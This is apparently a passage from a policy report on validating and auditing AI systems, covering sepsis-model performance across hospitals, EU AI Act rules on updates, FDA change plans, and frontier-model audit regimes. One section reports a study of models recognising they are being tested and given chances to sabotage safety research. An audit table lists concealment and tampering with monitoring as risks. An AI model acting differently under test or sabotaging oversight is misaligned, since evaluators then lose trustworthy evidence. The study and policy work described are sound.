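The new model did better than the old one everywhere, and its AUROC was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But an alert threshold from one site did not work well at another. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory's staff more false alarms.

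The model separated patients with sepsis from those without it best at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was rarer. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model's error rates there had stayed the same, about half of the alerts would have been correct instead of 20%.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. The model seems better at spotting infections patients arrive with than those they catch on the ward, and the two specialist centres, Michigan and Oregon, treat more complicated patients. The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so the study excluded them. The share of such cases depends on how quickly a hospital draws blood and gets the results,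 which a test of the software alone would not reveal.

All four systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before using it, so the differences in the table remained even after local adjustment. The study can't show how the model performs without that adjustment. Doctors were already receiving the alerts, which may have led them to order more of the antibiotics and cultures that the study used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it is, although sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the model was introduced. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally.

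### When does an update need a new assessment?

A vendor needs a new conformity assessment after an update if the AI Act counts the update as a substantial modification. Recital 128 of the Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Systems that keep learning after sale don't need a new assessment each time they adapt, provided the vendor defined and assessed those changes in advance.

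*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies these rules to a retailer's hiring tool. If the retailer starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. The retailer would then take on the legal duties of a provider. Other cases are less clear, such as retraining the tool on the past year's applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist or replacing the underlying LLM.

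*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed a vendor's description of planned changes must be. A vendor might write only that it "may replace the LLM with a newer one", without stating how well the newer one has to perform. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines.

CERRE wants most routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that vendors aren't afraid to improve their products. It received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from this. But CERRE also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. That seems necessary, because a vendor could otherwise replace most of a tool piece by piece without a new assessment.

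An update to one system can also undermine evidence about another. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor recalibrates a tool that estimates the risk of surgery. A second vendor's tool uses those estimates to decide when to warn nurses about a patient, and this second tool may then work less well even though nobody changed it. Similarly, if a new release of the CV tool gave everyone five more points, an employer with a cut-off of 70 would invite more people.

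### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for medical AI. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews this plan together with the original device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

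One company has published the results of such an update. Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the software uses the first version.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required the new version to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease and clear more than 80% of those without it. It also had to be "non-inferior", meaning the confidence interval for the difference between the versions had to stay above −10 percentage points.

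| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed, although the data don't show that it is better. It detected three more of the 83 patients with the disease, which could easily be chance. Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison much more precise, and the two versions gave different results for only 10 of the 300 patients.

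A margin of ten points is generous for a tool that finds only 41% of cases, though the fixed minimum of 30% limits how far performance could fall. The patients came from two American centres, and doctors collected their data between 2005 and 2018. The test is therefore good evidence that the update did no serious harm for patients like these, but it doesn't show that either version would work in a Kenyan hospital. The developer's own staff took part in the study, so a check by a second team would be useful.

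In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report that the EU may add similar plans to its medical device law. They consider this an improvement but warn that a plan covers only the changes a manufacturer can foresee. The CV tool's vendor can foresee replacing its LLM but not what the new model will be able to do, so its plan would have to specify tests and minimum results for any replacement.

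### Surveillance between assessments

Someone also has to notice unplanned changes. A body that certifies management systems under ISO/IEC 17021-1 audits each certified company at least once a year and renews the certificate every three years. If the CV tool's vendor ships a release every month, there may be a dozen between audits. The auditor can check whether the vendor tested each release, but will rarely repeat the tests.

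The vendor therefore has to do most of the surveillance itself. It could run every release on one fixed set of CVs and on a fresh sample of recent applications. If the score on the fixed set falls, the new release is probably worse. If only the score on the fresh sample falls, the applicants have probably changed. An authority could ask for both series of results as part of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after sale.

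### One update, and what it does to the evidence

Suppose the vendor replaces the LLM in release 4.2 of the CV tool and calls the result release 4.3. As CERRE notes, EU guidance on product rules does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a change has not affected. The LLM affects nearly everything the tool produces, so this saves less work than it would after a change to a minor part. The table shows which evidence the vendor would have to renew and which it could reuse in another country.

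| Evidence | Renew for release 4.3? | Reuse in another country? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for testing releases and handling incidents | No, but add the records for this release | Mostly, since they concern the vendor, but local duties may differ |
| Documents on the LLM and how its developer trained it | Yes | Yes, since the facts are the same everywhere |
| Format of the tool's logs | Only a quick check | Yes, unless local law requires more |
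| Share of suitable applicants found | Yes | No, since CVs, languages and qualifications differ |
| Impact ratios | Yes | No, since the groups and the applicants differ |
| Cut-off score for the shortlist | Yes | No, for the same reason as the sepsis threshold |
| Resistance to hidden instructions in CVs | Yes | Only in part, since attacks may work better in other languages |
| Recruiters' ability to overrule the tool | In part, since a new LLM may write more persuasive explanations | No, since it depends on recruiters' training and workload |

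A foreign authority can reuse documents and process audits because they describe the vendor and how it built the tool, which stay the same when the tool is used in another country. The authority may still want extra documents, but it has little reason to repeat an audit of the same release procedure. Accuracy, fairness and human oversight depend on the people who use the tool and the people it assesses, so they need to be tested locally.

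Some test results can be applied more widely if the laboratory reports them separately for each language and type of job. An employer who knows that the tool finds 90% of suitable applicants who write in English and 70% of those who write in Malay can work out an average for its own mix of applicants. This assumes that Malay speakers in one country write similar CVs to those in another. A small local sample would be enough to reveal a large error in that assumption. If the 70% figure holds locally, the tool should find about 70 of 100 suitable local applicants who write in Malay, and finding only 50 would be a clear sign that it does not hold.

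## How are general-purpose models assessed without agreed standards?

The CV-screening tool has one job, so an assessor can collect CVs and check whether it picks suitable people. The LLM inside it is a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many systems. The same model may write software for a bank and answer patients' questions for a clinic. An employer can estimate how well the CV tool works for its own applicants, but nobody can calculate the underlying model's average performance in use, because nobody knows the full mix of requests it will receive.

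Assessors of general-purpose models often test for the most harmful things a model could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. As in red teaming, a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model is incapable, because a better prompt, more attempts or an internet connection might have changed the result. A score on such a test is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do.

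### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in four Anthropic and OpenAI models from 2025. The study used Petri, the auditing tool in which one LLM invents a situation for another, to simulate an AI company where the model under test worked as a research assistant. The model had to help with safety research, some of it aimed at changing its own behaviour, and had opportunities to sabotage the work. An LLM judge flagged some transcripts as sabotage attempts, but people who read a sample of these found only false alarms.

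Good behaviour in tests is reassuring only if the models would behave the same way in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and in 36.3% when it reasoned first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Yet the Opus version did slightly better when researchers asked both models to distinguish tests from real use. A model may still recognise a test when its output doesn't mention one, so an assessor can't rule out the problem by searching transcripts for such mentions.

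More realistic simulations can make it harder for models to recognize a test. Souly and colleagues modified Petri to imitate a real coding assistant, and Sonnet 4.5 judged the new version less test-like than the original 74% of the time. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell the simulation from real work only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work. That may be unavoidable, because developers probably don't yet give models such high-stakes tasks.

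Assessors also have to decide how to measure the rate at which models become suspicious during an audit. Petri's auditor can go back and try another approach when this happens, so a single audit may contain several versions of the conversation. The same transcripts can give three different rates, depending on whether assessors count suspicion in the last version, in any version, or on average across versions.

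Even a realistic test covers only the set-up that the assessor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model, such as a looser filter or a new search tool, that make an earlier result out of date even though the model itself is the same. A developer may also run many versions of a model at once, so an auditor who tests the main product could miss a riskier version that the developer's own staff use.

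### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't specify the tests.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission in 2025. Its safety and security chapter concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers must assess, reduce and report such risks throughout a model's life. A developer that signs the code writes its own safety framework, in which it defines and justifies the level of risk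 it will accept. It sends this framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can use the code as evidence that they comply with the Act. Following it gives no presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only harmonised standards can create the presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, so developers are unlikely to get the presumption soon. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems took more than three years from request to publication, so a request in 2027 might not produce one for general-purpose models until 2030.

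The code also requires qualified, independent external evaluators to assess a model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception makes the definition of "qualified" important, because a very strict one would give developers an excuse to avoid external evaluation. But a loose definition would admit evaluators who can't do the work.

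The AI Office is working on a definition of a qualified independent evaluator. The European Commission's October 2026 report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, describes a proposal the office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The office would score evaluators on their qualifications, including knowledge of the particular risk and skill in testing for it, and on their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants mostly liked the proposal but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial independence. The report gives only the office's current views, which may change. A finished scoring system would make evaluators more comparable, but they could still use different tests.

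### Three state laws and a White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law requires an annual third-party audit, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

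Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The state's House of Representatives passed it by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and later publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

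The audit covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the text. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the scope more broadly, as the law's obligations in general. A framework must cover certain subjects, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models, and the developer decides what to promise on each. An auditor can therefore find that a framework covers the required subjects and that the developer follows it, but the law sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be.

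Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice. This is true of the duty to have a framework, but not of the commitments it contains.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent board members that oversees the other three layers.

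The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could start work a month before the company finishes writing its standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for completing the audits. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors as well, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Auditors who expect to win this work have an interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable given how cheaply Gujarat's auditors worked.

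| Arrangement | Outside assessment | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions | The model's risks, which the developer compares with limits in its own framework |
| California's SB 53 | No annual audit | Nothing, unless the developer hires someone |
| New York's RAISE Act | No annual audit | Nothing, unless the developer hires someone |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Whether the developer's framework covers the required subjects and the developer follows it |
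| White House accord | Yes, but voluntary | Whether the company's own controls work |

### Why two favourable audits may not be comparable

Suppose two imaginary developers each have a rule about models that can hack. The first promises extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. The second developer's threshold is 50% of the same tasks, with ten attempts at each. The second rule looks more lenient. But if a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

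1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Take a model with a 10% chance on every task. With one attempt, it solves about 10% of the tasks, so the first developer could release it without the safeguards. With ten attempts, it solves about 65%, so the second developer would have to add them. Both developers could follow their frameworks perfectly and receive favourable audits, even though they treated the same model in opposite ways. (Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts usually help less than this.)

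Developers also use different tasks and tools, and worry about different risks. As with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, two favourable audits show that both developers kept their promises, but not whose model is safer. This matters more for general-purpose models because thousands of products may depend on a single one.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how thorough their examination was. The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the readiness estimates date from January 2026.

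| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Some internal information about the models; samples of logs; safety documents; interviews | Everything inside all models; training data; any process or decision | Tamper-evident records of computing; inspections at short notice |
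| Evidence | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; some red teaming | Repeats of some of the company's tests; a check that customers get the tested model | Constant monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Checks on hardware; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
| What it could miss | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Entirely new ways to cheat |
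| Ready | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

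The levels describe the depth of an examination, as the Common Criteria's levels do for IT security, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. Two AAL-2 reports should be about equally trustworthy, but if each auditor assessed a company against that company's own framework, a reader couldn't use the reports to rank the companies.

For that, auditors would need common criteria, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there are none with enough detail and general acceptance. Its plan for making audits reproducible has several parts:

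- Auditors follow a standard process, from scoping to reporting, and automate procedures where they can.
- They register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they see any results.
- They record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work.
- Companies agree not to keep the test questions or train models on them without the auditor's consent. Auditors can hide marker text in the questions to detect later whether a company did so.
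- Each conclusion lists the model version and safety settings on which it depends, and lapses if these change materially.

These measures would let a second auditor check the first one's work, which is an improvement on a confidential report. They don't establish that two auditors would reach the same conclusions, and nobody has yet agreed on how large a change is "material". Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from greater demand for audits.

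### Conditions for independent evaluation

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum recommends as a baseline for contracts between developers and evaluators, deals with the conditions in which evaluators work. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation and draws on it for these conditions:

- The evaluator's pay doesn't depend on the results.
- The evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
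- The evaluator chooses the metrics, the ways of bringing out a behaviour and the criteria for success, and doesn't merely validate the developer's choices.
- A clear agreement sets out the evaluator's rights and obligations and the permitted uses of its access.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses such agreements in more detail. A developer can protect its secrets by issuing laptops to evaluators, logging their activity and escorting them. But if the developer also controls their notes, outsiders have less reason to believe their report. Evaluators also need legal protection, and rotating them between companies can keep them from becoming too friendly with any one company.

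Letting evaluators choose their own methods makes evaluations more independent but harder to compare, because two evaluators will probably choose different tests. One solution is for every evaluator to run a small common set of tests and spend the rest of its time on tests of its own. The common tests would allow a rough comparison, and the others might reveal unexpected problems.

### What developers and outsiders publish

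Public reports are even less uniform. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources such as research papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 231 (93%) included outsiders' results, only 37 (15%) included developers' results about their own models, and 20 included both.

The study covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and rigorously. But they can't find out where training data came from or how much a company paid its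 data workers unless the developer tells them. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a rule required them.

Reuel and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in their search for outside research, which may have made outside researchers look more rigorous than they are. They also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because these covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. The study therefore does not show how well developers report on dangerous abilities.

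The new audit duties won't close these gaps, because the state laws concentrate on catastrophic risks. The CV tool's vendor, choosing between two LLMs in 2028, may be able to read audits of how their developers manage the risk of cyberattacks, but it will probably still have to test for itself whether either model treats women's CVs differently.

### Standardise now or wait?

The main argument for waiting to set standards is that testing methods are changing quickly. For this reason, NIST chose not to prescribe methods in its 2025 outline for a general standard on AI testing. The Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks as still in development. If a standard had required the original version of Petri, assessors might have had to keep using a simulation that models recognised more easily than its replacement. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns against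 locking in immature practices, even though it supports a standard process.

The argument for setting standards now is that audits are starting without them. The six companies in the White House accord will each agree on methods with their auditors, and those methods may be hard to change once software and contracts depend on them. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed an EU body that would publish and regularly update evaluation standards, approve outside evaluators and check their methods. It would also identify evaluations for which a standard would not improve safety. Regular updates would address much of the concern about lock-in, provided the body worked faster than the committees writing the AI Act's standards.

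Developers want some guidance too. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, asks for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models. It also supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", wording that would leave a lot to the developer's discretion.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the standards cover reporting first. Without agreeing on which test is best, developers could report the exact model version, the safety settings, the tools, the number of attempts at each task and how often the model mentioned being in a test. If the two imaginary developers had published the result of every attempt, anyone could have applied either rule to either model. Rules on evaluators' independence could also be set now, because they don't depend on the latest test methods.

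Pass marks for abilities such as sabotage should wait until assessors can reliably measure those abilities in models that may recognise they are being tested. Until then, a common set of tests could have an expiry date, so that someone has to review it. The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already share guidance on automated testing, which would be a sensible starting point for a reporting format. If they agreed on a format in 2027, Illinois's auditors could use it from their first audits in 2028.
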